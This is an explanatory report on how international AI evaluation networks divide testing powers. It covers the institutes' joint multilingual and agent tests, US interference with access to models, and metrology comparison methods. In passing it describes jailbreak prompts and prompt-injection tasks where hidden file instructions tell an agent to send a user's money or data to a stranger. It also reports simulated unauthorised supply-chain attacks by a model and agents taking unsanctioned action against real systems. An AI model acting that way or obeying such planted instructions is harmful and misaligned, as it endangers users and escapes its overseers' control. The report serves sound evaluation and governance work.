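# International AI evaluation networks: how national and central bodies divide authority, and whether the centre grows

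## What an AI evaluation network is and which powers it divides

An AI evaluation network is a group of public bodies in different countries that test advanced AI models and share the methods, the results or the testing itself. These are general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other firms build into their own products. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable at any given time. Some networks have a central body that acts for all the members, which may be anything from a secretariat of a few people to an authority with legal powers.

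An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A recent example is DualChem, which Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem's 600 chemistry questions, whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the models answered about half the questions correctly, the best of them about two thirds, and they mostly answered even the questions they had flagged as open to misuse. Scale kept the questions private because a model that had trained on them could score well without having the skill.

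Other evaluations test how a model behaves. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software or services that others rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

If a model scores 67% on a test, someone has to judge what the score means. Someone, often a different body, also needs the power to act on that judgment, for example by deciding whether the model should go on sale. Networks differ in how they divide these powers between their members and the centre.

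### Why governments test together, and why they hold back

Developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, but the risks affect every country (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026). Every government could in principle run its own tests, but few have enough staff. When Araujo, Fort and Guest wrote *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the US institute had around a dozen staff, and Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to adopt other institutes' evaluations. Money is also short, and the US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

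Even well-staffed teams gain from agreeing on methods. Two laboratories can test the same model and reach different results because one let the model run for longer or marked its answers more strictly. The institutes' international network published guidance on these settings in July 2026, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives comparability as a main reason for it. An essay from the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, adds that countries that exchange methods and benchmarks need not each reinvent them. The essay argues for a federation without central control by analogy with the internet, but gives no example of such a federation testing a model.

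National security concerns work against all this. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading US developers, to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a senior official explained that US systems had to be secure before partners received the models, and that the developers were "American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. Within three weeks the administration had apparently reversed its position, according to a newspaper report relayed in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither the White House nor the developers had yet commented on that report.

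The testers themselves also worry about security. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK institute recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Evaluators also have reason to keep some information from one another. The Canadian institute argues for openness about methods but would still withhold hazardous datasets and techniques for defeating a model's safeguards.

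Trade secrets are a further obstacle, because a thorough test needs access to what developers guard most closely. When OpenAI signed agreements with four private evaluators in late 2026, the material they might see included unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A foreign government's laboratory is harder for a developer to admit. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a study from the defence think tank RUSI, advises against letting security concerns impede safety-critical work, but developers would still have a commercial reason to refuse. Governments that hope their own firms will lead the field also have little to gain from a foreign laboratory's bad finding about those firms.

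### Institutes and regulators

Two kinds of public body deal with AI safety, and they do quite different jobs, though much writing on AI governance treats both as regulators.

A national institute evaluates the models that developers agree to show it, usually without power to order anything. The UK institute describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary collaborations, and Schwab and colleagues note that the institute has no statutory mandate and that companies choose which models to submit. A national regulator can demand information, order changes or impose fines under its country's law. If a developer refuses to cooperate, an institute can only ask again or publish the refusal, while a regulator can issue an order and go to court.

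Even careful research doesn't clearly separate evaluation from regulation. Schwab and colleagues count nine "dedicated AI regulators" in a sample of twenty jurisdictions that leaves out the United States and China, but five of the nine, including the UK institute, have no enforcement powers. Eleven of the jurisdictions have some evaluation body, and only the European Union's can act on what it finds. Of 136 provisions on evaluation and verification, six are in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, apply to the company that built the model.

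The boundary is less clear in practice than in law. Araujo and colleagues suggest that the first institutes obtained access partly because they belonged to governments, and a company that refused could expect harsher measures later. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that firms there treat ministry guidance as an order. Formal duties can also be weaker than they sound. In October 2026 a White House task force declared that AI companies must report security incidents involving their models, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI the following month over what he called a loss of control, is in a stronger position because a court can compel an answer.

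Neither kind of body has much power outside its borders. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control over AI, lists this as a structural limit of the institutes, along with their inability to compel a pause or impose a sanction. A network can give a small country findings that it could not produce alone, but the country gains no new power over a foreign developer unless the members also agree to create one.

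### Five questions about any network

Five questions show how a network divides its powers: who gets access to the model, who sets the test method, who makes the finding, who acts on it, and who pays.

Evaluators can have more or less access to a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get a restricted version of the model, little information about it and not much time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the word, so the parties have to work out its meaning case by case.

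The method covers the choice of questions, the computing time the model may use, the scoring and, in principle, the pass mark. Most governments have not set a pass mark. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of provisions requiring safety tests specify no threshold and no condition for failure. In practice, whoever runs the test then decides what counts as passing.

A finding is an evaluator's judgement based on the results, such as that a model gives a novice substantial help in making a chemical weapon. Its value depends on who may publish it and who can put pressure on the evaluators. In 2026 the US centre stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the centre might soften its findings in deference to the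 industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and money.

A body acts on a finding when it delays a release, attaches conditions to it, or fines the developer. One body can evaluate a model and another can act on the findings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that institutes or other independent parties test a model and that a regulator decide, based on the results, whether the developer may deploy it.

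Who pays for an evaluation matters because the payer limits what the tester can discover. The UK institute warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate a model's capacity for cyberattack, because the result depends on how much computing the tester buys. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute said that the most informative evaluations may be expensive ones.

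### One release under three arrangements

Suppose a developer in country A plans to release a model called Heron in countries A, B and C on the same day. All three governments worry that Heron could help a novice make a chemical weapon. A and B have capable institutes, but C has two chemists and a small budget.

With no centre, each institute negotiates for itself. The developer gives A's institute five weeks with Heron, gives B's four days, and does not answer C. A and B each write their own questions and choose how to score the answers. A finds little danger and B finds a good deal, and nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the time each had, the questions or the scoring. B's regulator orders changes, A's does nothing, and C's has no finding to use. Each country pays for its own work, and the developer goes through two examinations. The three could save effort through mutual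 recognition, which means agreeing to accept each other's findings without repeating the work. C would gain most from this, but it would still have to choose between A's finding and B's.

A coordinating centre changes the first three steps. The members agree on one set of questions and one way of scoring, and a small secretariat maintains both. The network makes a single request for access on behalf of all members, which the developer may still refuse. The members then appoint B's institute as lead evaluator, the national body that carries out an assessment for the whole network (medicines regulators call it the rapporteur). One of C's chemists joins the team. B drafts the finding, the others comment, and the network publishes a single text. Each country still decides for itself how to act, so three regulators may read the same finding and still reach three different decisions. Members pay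 their own staff and contribute to the secretariat. Access is the weak point, because the secretariat can only protest if A's government asks the developer to keep Heron from foreigners.

An authoritative centre has its own legal powers, granted by a treaty or a statute. It can require the developer to hand over Heron. It sets the method, probably with committees of national experts, makes the finding, and can order the developer to delay the release or strengthen the safeguards in all three countries. It may also have exclusive competence, which means that no other body may exercise the same legal power. B's regulator must then refer its suspicions to the centre and cannot act alone. The centre's members fund it, or it charges developers fees. C now has as much protection as A. But if the centre's test misses the danger, there may be no second test to catch it, and A has to accept that outsiders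 can stop its own company's product.

Existing bodies rarely fit one of these arrangements in every respect. A centre may set methods for everyone but have no power to act, or it may, like the EU's AI Office, have strong powers over general-purpose models while national authorities supervise most other AI products.

### Centralisation, expansion and pacing

Centralisation is the transfer of tasks, powers or resources from national bodies to the central body. Remit expansion is any growth in the central body's tasks and powers, whether or not they come from national bodies. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes trouble, as a small example shows.

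Suppose a network has three institutes with thirty staff each and a secretariat of ten. The secretariat could grow to twenty-five in two ways. In the first, each institute closes its chemistry team of five, and the secretariat hires fifteen chemists to do their work. In the second, the secretariat hires fifteen people to keep a register of incidents in which AI agents escaped from their test environments, a job the members have asked it to do and nobody had done before. Either way, its share of the network's staff rises from a tenth to more than a fifth. Only the first is centralisation, because the institutes lose their chemistry work and their combined staff falls from ninety to seventy-five. In the second, they keep all their staff and tasks. Identifying centralisation therefore requires knowing who previously did the secretariat's new work, not just how many people it employs.

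Pacing means controlling how fast powers move to the centre and how often the network revises its methods and deadlines to keep up with AI. It does not mean slowing AI development. The pace of revision matters more in AI than in most fields, because models learn widely circulated tests and an evaluation can lose its value within a few product generations. The right speed for transferring powers is harder to judge. A central body that receives a power early may not yet be able to use it, but waiting may leave nobody in charge during a crisis.

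### Why older fields serve as evidence

The first AI institutes date from November 2023, which is too recent to show whether central bodies gain power over time. Four fields with longer records each resemble AI evaluation in a particular way. In measurement, national laboratories make their results comparable through a shared bureau that cannot give them orders. European medicines agencies divide the work of assessing products sold in many countries. In finance and telecoms, national supervisors work with European bodies to oversee firms that operate across borders. In nuclear safeguards, international inspectors have had to gain access to sites that governments would rather keep closed. Each comparison has limits. For example, unlike a kilogram, a model can change between measurements, because its developer can alter it the week after a test.

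The choice of fields also introduces a bias, because their central bodies have all lasted, most of them for decades. Networks that collapsed after a few years leave thinner records and attract fewer historians, so they are under-represented. A centre that loses its tasks is more likely to close, which means a set of survivors will tend to exaggerate how often centres grow. It will also make whatever rules the survivors had look better than they are. The histories partly correct for this by recording powers that members refused to hand over or later took back.

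## The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science

The national institutes have their own network, which is close to the coordinating centre in the Heron example but has less at its centre. Its ten members write joint guidance and have run joint tests. No member can give another orders, and the network has no right to access a developer's models.

### From Seoul to San Diego

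Ten countries and the European Union agreed to form the network in May 2024, during a virtual session of the AI summit that South Korea and the UK hosted. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Euronews reported that scientists from publicly backed institutes would share what they knew about models' risks, capabilities and limitations, and that the institutes would monitor "specific AI safety incidents".

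The network started work in November 2024 with a slightly different list of members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya had joined, while Germany and Italy were represented only through the EU. The US member, then called the US AI Safety Institute, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI claims in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it founded the network.

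The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members confirmed the present name at a meeting in San Diego hosted by CAISI, and the UK took on the new role of Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published that month, attributes the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names.

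The network's task had also narrowed. The Seoul signatories had planned to monitor incidents, but when the members described their work in December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026, they wrote about measurement and evaluation and left out incident monitoring.

### What the coordinator can do

The UK government described the coordinator's job as helping to shape rigorous ways of measuring AI across the world. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* committed the institute to leading work that year to turn the members' discussions into detailed guidance. The coordinator can therefore bring members together, suggest topics and lead the drafting of guidance. Neither statement gives it authority to assign a test to another institute, ask a developer for a model on behalf of all members, or settle a disagreement.

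The network's announcements and guidance also describe no secretariat, shared budget, voting rule or treaty. Members describe what they have agreed as a consensus, and each seems to pay for its own staff and computing. This arrangement is cheap and quick to set up, and a government can probably join without asking its parliament for anything and leave just as easily.

### Testing in ten languages

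The members have published three joint exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024, and two larger exercises followed in 2025.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual test that Singapore led in February 2025. The institutes wanted to know whether a model's safeguards hold when the user writes in a language other than English. They started with 699 English prompts, some of them harmless, on five subjects: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards). They translated most of the set into nine languages, including French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu, which took more than 6,000 new translations.

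Singapore put the prompts to two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Both are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the model's parameters and run it. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not. Speakers of each language at the institutes then marked the answers themselves, and their marks overrode the third model's where the two differed.

One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. The institutes did not disclose which was which, so no regulator could have used the finding against either company. Results in every other language were within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Jailbreaks worked best, particularly in languages other than English, but English answers on privacy were worse than those in several other languages.

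The machine judge was less reliable than these averages suggest. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, though on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. Most often, they disagreed because the judge had accepted an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and carried a warning, while the human marker rejected it because so much detail amounted to encouragement.

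### Testing agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task. All nine members other than the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise's two strands. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cyberattacks.

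Singapore's strand used 156 tasks in English and eight other languages, with simulated tools. In some tasks the request was plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In others the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. In a third group the request was innocent but ambiguous, such as emailing someone when the address book listed two people with that name.

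The larger of the two models passed 46% of the time on average and the smaller 23%. These figures are lower than those from the conversation test, though the models and tasks also differed. The pass rates measure more than safety, because the markers also failed agents that refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. Each result came from a single run, and a gap of two percentage points amounted to about three tasks.

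Two models served as judges this time. One disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. Some judges passed it because it hadn't finished the task, although the human markers failed it for starting.

In the British strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-source models on two existing hacking tests. In each task, the agent had ten attempts to find a string of text hidden behind a security weakness. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The United States did not participate, but the testers used CAISI's version of the harder test.

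### Why two institutes might disagree

Neither 2025 exercise directly measured how much results differ between independent institutes. Singapore ran the whole multilingual test, and only Australia and Japan repeated parts of it, in Mandarin and Japanese, with slightly different computing set-ups. In the cyber strand, the three institutes first matched their set-ups and then each deliberately varied different settings. Measuring the differences among ten institutes would require all ten to test the same model separately and compare results, as measurement laboratories do with physical objects.

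The exercises did show why such results would differ. The choice of test mattered most. At the same settings, one model solved about 68% of attempts on the easier hacking test and 11% on the harder one. Its score on the easier test also fell by about 39% when the testers raised its temperature, which makes output more random, from 0.55 to 1.15. The other model's success rate hardly changed. Two institutes that picked different tests could therefore report very different levels of danger from the same model, even if both did their work properly.

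Faulty tests also caused failures. One puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", and the mistake accounted for four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as a missing internet connection, in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. A more capable model might have worked around these faults, but an institute that didn't read the logs would have attributed every failure to the model.

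Markers also disagreed, sometimes for good reasons. They differed over whether it was always unsafe for an agent to unblock a website, and whether it could send personal data to a doctor without hiding the patient's name. Some markers gave a verdict on doubtful cases while others left them out. The Canadian team judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, which spoiled a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, because that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

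Such findings also become outdated. In the cyber strand, the two models performed almost no better with a budget above a million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). A year later, with newer models, the British institute issued its warning about low-budget tests.

### Who ran the models

Not every institute that took part in a joint exercise ran tests itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) coded what each institute did in all three exercises, based on the published record. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office did so in the agent exercise. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three.

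Kenya's role still grew. In the multilingual exercise, its staff marked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. For the agent exercise, they also wrote ten new fraud tasks and the tools for them. They are listed as co-authors of both reports. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own instruments. Kenya therefore influenced what the institutes tested but, as far as the published record shows, had no means of repeating the test by itself.

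Money doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Canada is a rich country and had much the same role. Using one platform in one place also removes a source of variation between languages. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents cannot show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles, but they do identify a drawback. The machine judges in the agent exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member of the network, and Kenya, which was best placed to spot the errors in Kiswahili, had little control over the judges.

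### What the members agreed about method

The members published their first list of agreed principles in February 2026. Under these principles, evaluators should decide what a test is for before designing it, and say whether it measures a model's best or ordinary performance. They should explain their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work, check the transcripts for faults, and state how uncertain the results are. They should also report each evaluation separately, in terms a policymaker can follow, and consider other languages and cultures. Several of these principles address problems that arose in the joint exercises.

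Five questions stayed open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm
- what to test first when money and people are short
- which information to share and which to hold back
- how flexible a standard report template should be
- how to test a whole AI system, as opposed to the model inside it

Members have different reasons for taking part. The British minister for AI spoke of making trust the foundation of progress, while NIST wrote that CAISI would use the network to advocate for US interests and to "counter authoritarian influence". NIST added that the consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including a draft guide to automated testing. Governments with different aims can still agree on how to score a test, which may be why the network has made the most progress in that area.

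The Network's members completed a fuller guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, when they met in Seoul in July 2026. The guide is for third-party evaluators (organisations that test models they did not build) and draws heavily on NIST's guidance.

Much of the advice concerns how to measure a model's abilities fairly. An evaluator usually has to adjust the wording of the questions and the model's settings before the model performs well. If the evaluator adjusts them using the questions that produce the final score, the score will partly reflect tailoring to those questions. The members therefore recommend dividing the questions into three sets. With a test of 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with 4, tune the settings on 150, and keep 46 unseen until the final run.

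To make results comparable, the guide also advises evaluators always to mark different models' answers with the same criteria and judges, but it does not always require the same prompts. A prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do, so identical prompts can give a misleading comparison when the aim is to find the most each model can achieve. The guide also recommends recording the settings, whether the safeguards were on and which company's servers ran the model, since two providers may serve the same model with different capabilities. Finally, it advises evaluators to check machine judges against human markers on a sample, and the exercises amply support this precaution.

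The guide covers only existing automated tests, most of which measure capability. It leaves out much of what worries governments about frontier models, including tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and experiments on whether a model helps people do things they could not otherwise do. It also does not cover how to interpret results, so two institutes that followed it exactly could give Heron the same score and still disagree about whether the model was safe to release.

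Individual members have since tried to answer some of the open questions. According to the AI Security Institute, France's institute recommends starting from the decision the test is meant to inform, and running light tests before expensive ones. Singapore's institute has written about testing whole systems, and Canada's has written about what evaluators should disclose. The network has not adopted these views. Agents are next on the members' agenda, a year after their first joint test of agents.

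### When one member's government controls another's access

This work on method depends on institutes having access to models they can test. In 2026 the US government showed twice that it could cut off that access.

In June it directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* notes that the episode raised questions about the evidence for the order and how anyone could have the order reviewed.

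The second occasion was in September, when Washington asked for new models to be kept from the British institute. It apparently withdrew the request in October. Much of this story rests on press reports, but Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, confirmed on 12 October that his government had been working with Washington "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release. He also said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest generation. He did not say that Britain had lost access.

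The rest of the British account comes from news reports. Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, had reported the request and that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation for withholding its latest Mythos model. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October and wrote that Narayan had lobbied for it, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III. Neither Bloomberg nor The Straits Times gave the terms or duration of the new arrangement. When Bloomberg asked Narayan about this, he replied that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

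The institute belonged to the network's coordinator, but that role did not protect it. Each institute arranges access to unreleased models directly with developers, so a developer's home government can interrupt that access without breaking any network rule. The government does not always need a legal order to do so. The June directive was binding, but in September a request was apparently enough, at least in Anthropic's case. Developers have many reasons to stay on good terms with their home government.

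The reversal also seems to have helped only one member. The reports concern access for the British institute, and nothing in them suggests that Japan, Canada or Kenya gained anything. Other members could still benefit if Britain shared its findings, but they would then depend on both Washington and London. An order like the one in June could be worse for them, because the US government regards almost everyone at a foreign institute as a foreign national.

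Open-weight models partly solve the problem of access, because nobody can recall a model that an institute has already downloaded. Most of the models in the 2025 exercises were open-weight, which let institutes work together without negotiating access. But the network has published no joint test of an unreleased frontier model, and only a test before release can inform the decision to release.

### Is the coordination only nominal?

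Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argued in April that the United States had withdrawn from joint testing and that the network's coordinating function was therefore "increasingly nominal". The published record supports part of this. The US helped lead the pilot but was missing from the third exercise. Adan and colleagues, writing in November 2026, found no published exercise after the third, so the network went from three exercises in nine months to none published in more than a year.

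The claim goes too far in treating joint testing as the network's only form of coordination. The third exercise went ahead with nine members. The US stayed in the network, hosted the San Diego meeting five months later, and supplied much of the basis for the 2026 guidance. Rost could not have known about the July guide or the Seoul meeting, but the February principles were already public. Since the agent exercise, members have done less joint testing and have written more about how to test.

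The network's coordination on method is real, though voluntary, and the next test will be whether institutes follow the guide when they report on models. The members had not given the network any role in access. The coordinator's post slightly expands the centre's remit, because the UK took on the drafting of guidance, but this is not centralisation, because no other institute gave up a task or a power. The members no longer mention monitoring incidents when they describe what the network does.

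By late 2026 some members were seeking stronger arrangements outside the network. In September the leaders of Australia, Canada and Singapore and the president of the European Commission joined a call for mandatory pre-release testing by independent evaluators with sufficient access. The United States did not sign, according to Biometric Update.

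## Measurement institutes and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures

The AI institutes have not yet measured how much their results would differ if each tested the same model separately. National measurement institutes have made such comparisons with physical objects for decades. These laboratories, such as NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain, keep their countries' reference standards for mass, voltage, time and other quantities. Since 1999 they have had a formal arrangement for comparing their results and accepting one another's certificates. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, is at the centre of this arrangement. It has its own laboratories but no power over the national ones.

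### What the institutes sign

Seventeen nations signed the Metre Convention, the treaty that created the Bureau, in 1875, and 64 states now belong to it. The Bureau works under an International Committee (CIPM) of eighteen members, each from a different country. The committee answers to a General Conference (CGPM) in which every state has one vote, according to BIPM's *28th meeting of the CGPM* (2026).

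The CIPM drew up the Mutual Recognition Arrangement (CIPM MRA) in 1999 to deal with a problem in selling instruments abroad. An instrument's accuracy may depend on a calibration by the manufacturer's national institute, and the foreign customer wants to know whether to trust that calibration.

NSAI's *The essential points of the BIPM Mutual Recognition Arrangement (MRA)* explains that institute directors, rather than ministers, sign the arrangement. They agree to accept one another's calibration certificates, but only for the quantities, ranges and uncertainties that the issuing institute has registered. An institute that has registered only its calibration of one-kilogram weights gets no recognition for its thermometer calibrations. Governments can base trade agreements on the certificates, and they decide for themselves how to use a measurement.

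Only one institute per state may sign the CIPM MRA, but it can name other organisations to cover particular measurements. The National Research Council signed for Canada, and a company, TransCanada Calibrations, covers the flow of pressurised natural gas. BIPM's *CIPM MRA participants* shows that CARICOM, the Caribbean regional community, signed for several small states. A country can therefore take part without a full set of laboratories.

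### Claims, peer review and the public database

An institute must state what it can measure, over what range and with what uncertainty, before its certificates gain recognition. Metrologists call each claim a calibration and measurement capability. For example, an institute might claim that it can calibrate one-kilogram weights with an uncertainty of 50 micrograms.

Other institutes then review the claim, beginning with those in the same regional organisation. The six regional organisations cover Europe, Asia and the Pacific, the Americas, Eurasia, Africa and the Gulf. Reviewers from other regions may then examine the claim again before the Bureau publishes it in a public database. The regional organisations also run comparisons among their members and oversee the members' quality systems, according to *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*, which Henson and Guliyeva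 wrote for the Bureau. A joint committee of the regional organisations and the Bureau, chaired by the Bureau's director, coordinates the reviews.

In November 2026 the BIPM's database listed 262 participating institutes and 26,448 capabilities. It also listed 1,290 key comparisons, which test the main techniques in a field, and 786 supplementary comparisons, which cover more specialised or regional needs. The two newest capabilities, both in frequency measurement, came from Uzbekistan.

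European institutes held 44% of the registered capabilities in 2020 and African institutes 2.5%, according to the consultancy Mesopartner. Recognition is open to all institutes on the same terms, but an institute must first have a capability to register.

### A key comparison, step by step

A committee of specialists starts a key comparison by choosing the object, the quantity to measure, the participants and the route. The organisers also appoint a pilot, the institute that runs the comparison. BIPM's *Annual Review 2025* describes the pilot's job as carrying out the agreed plan, so the pilot has little freedom to redesign the comparison to suit itself. The thermometry committee, the CCT, advises settling some decisions about the analysis at this stage. Otherwise participants could argue for whichever method made their own result look best.

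The pilot then sends the object, known as a travelling standard, to each institute in turn. Each institute measures it independently and sends back a result and a standard uncertainty. The standard uncertainty is the standard deviation of the values the institute thinks the quantity could reasonably have, given all the possible sources of error.

Participants don't see one another's results until all have reported. Bich, Cox and colleagues (2002) set out the rules in *Proposed guidelines for the evaluation of key comparison data*. If a result looks odd, the pilot asks that institute to check its arithmetic, but does not reveal how far out the result is or in which direction. If the institute finds no mistake, the result stands. The pilot then sends all participants a confidential draft listing every result by institute. After that, nobody may change or withdraw a result unless all participants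 agree and there is clear evidence of a fault, such as damage to the travelling standard.

The pilot calculates a reference value and each institute's deviation from it, and the final report goes into the public database. An institute cannot hide a poor result, and reviewers can consider it when they assess the institute's claims.

### The formulas

Bich and colleagues proposed a standard calculation, which Cox (2002) also treated in a journal article, *The evaluation of key comparison data*. Suppose n institutes report results x₁ to xₙ with standard uncertainties u₁ to uₙ. The reference value y is their weighted mean:

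y = (x₁/u₁² + … + xₙ/uₙ²) ÷ (1/u₁² + … + 1/uₙ²)

An institute with half the uncertainty of another therefore has four times the weight. The standard uncertainty of the reference value, u(y), follows from the same weights:

1/u(y)² = 1/u₁² + … + 1/uₙ²

Each institute's deviation is its result minus the reference value, and the expanded uncertainty of that deviation is twice its standard uncertainty:

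dᵢ = xᵢ − y

U(dᵢ) = 2 × √(uᵢ² − u(y)²)

The factor of 2, called the coverage factor, gives a range with about 95% confidence if the errors follow a normal distribution. The formula subtracts u(y)² because the mean includes the institute's own result, so the two are positively correlated.

The reference value makes sense only if the results are consistent, and a chi-squared test checks this:

χ² = (x₁ − y)²/u₁² + … + (xₙ − y)²/uₙ²

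If the institutes have judged their uncertainties well, χ² should be near n − 1, the number of degrees of freedom. The results fail the test if chance alone would produce a χ² that large less than 5% of the time. The limit is 5.99 with three institutes and 3.84 with two.

### The same calculation for an AI model

Suppose three institutes, P, Q and R, each measure how often Heron, the invented model from the first section, completes a set of chemistry tasks. P reports 0.42, Q 0.47 and R 0.61, with standard uncertainties of 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04. The weighted mean is about 0.48, with a standard uncertainty of 0.019.

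| Institute | Result | Standard uncertainty | Deviation from 0.48 | Expanded uncertainty of the deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.42 | 0.03 | −0.061 | 0.047 |
| Q | 0.47 | 0.03 | −0.011 | 0.047 |
| R | 0.61 | 0.04 | +0.129 | 0.071 |

Chi-squared is about 14.7 on two degrees of freedom, far above the limit of 5.99. If the three institutes were measuring the same thing and had stated their uncertainties correctly, a disagreement this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand comparisons. A report should therefore not give 0.48 as Heron's success rate.

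R's deviation is well outside its expanded uncertainty, but so is P's, because R pulls the mean away from P's value. Without R, the mean of the other two is 0.445 and chi-squared falls to about 1.4, below the limit of 3.84. Removing P instead leaves Q and R in disagreement, with a chi-squared of 7.8. R is therefore the only one of the three whose removal restores agreement.

R's result could still be right. The calculation identifies which results agree, and P and Q could share a mistake. Before removing R's result, the institutes should check whether all three tested the same version of Heron with the same safeguards, and whether one allowed more attempts, more computing or better tools. They should also compare how they marked the answers and read the logs for faults in the test environment. If a missing internet connection spoiled some of P's and Q's runs, R's result is the one to keep.

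The uncertainties also need checking. A standard uncertainty of 0.03 is roughly what chance alone would produce with 270 independent tasks. If P counted only this chance variation, it left out the effects of the prompt, the settings and the judge. Its true uncertainty is then larger, and the results might be compatible after all.

Whether to average the results also depends on what the institutes wanted to know. If they wanted to know how Heron performs under fixed, ordinary conditions, an average of comparable results makes sense. If they wanted to know what a determined user could get out of Heron, R may simply have tested it more skilfully, and its 0.61 is the most important of the three numbers because removing it would hide what such a user might achieve.

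### When the institutes cannot explain a disagreement

If the investigation finds nothing and R will not withdraw, Bich and colleagues recommend replacing the weighted mean with the median, which one stray result barely affects. A computer draws many possible sets of results from the stated uncertainties, takes the median of each set, and averages the medians. For Heron this gives about 0.47. The median remains reliable if up to about a third of the results are discrepant, so this example is at the limit.

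Another solution, from Cox's *The evaluation of key comparison data* (2007), is to find the largest subset of results that agree, which here would be P and Q. The chemistry committee's guide, CCQM's *Estimation of a consensus KCRV and associated Degrees of Equivalence* (2013), includes methods that add the same extra variance to every institute's uncertainty. With enough added to reconcile the three results, one common version puts Heron's success rate at about 0.50, with a standard uncertainty of nearly 0.06. This estimate is less precise than the others, but it probably reflects the uncertainty better when the institutes suspect hidden differences in their set-ups, as AI evaluators often should.

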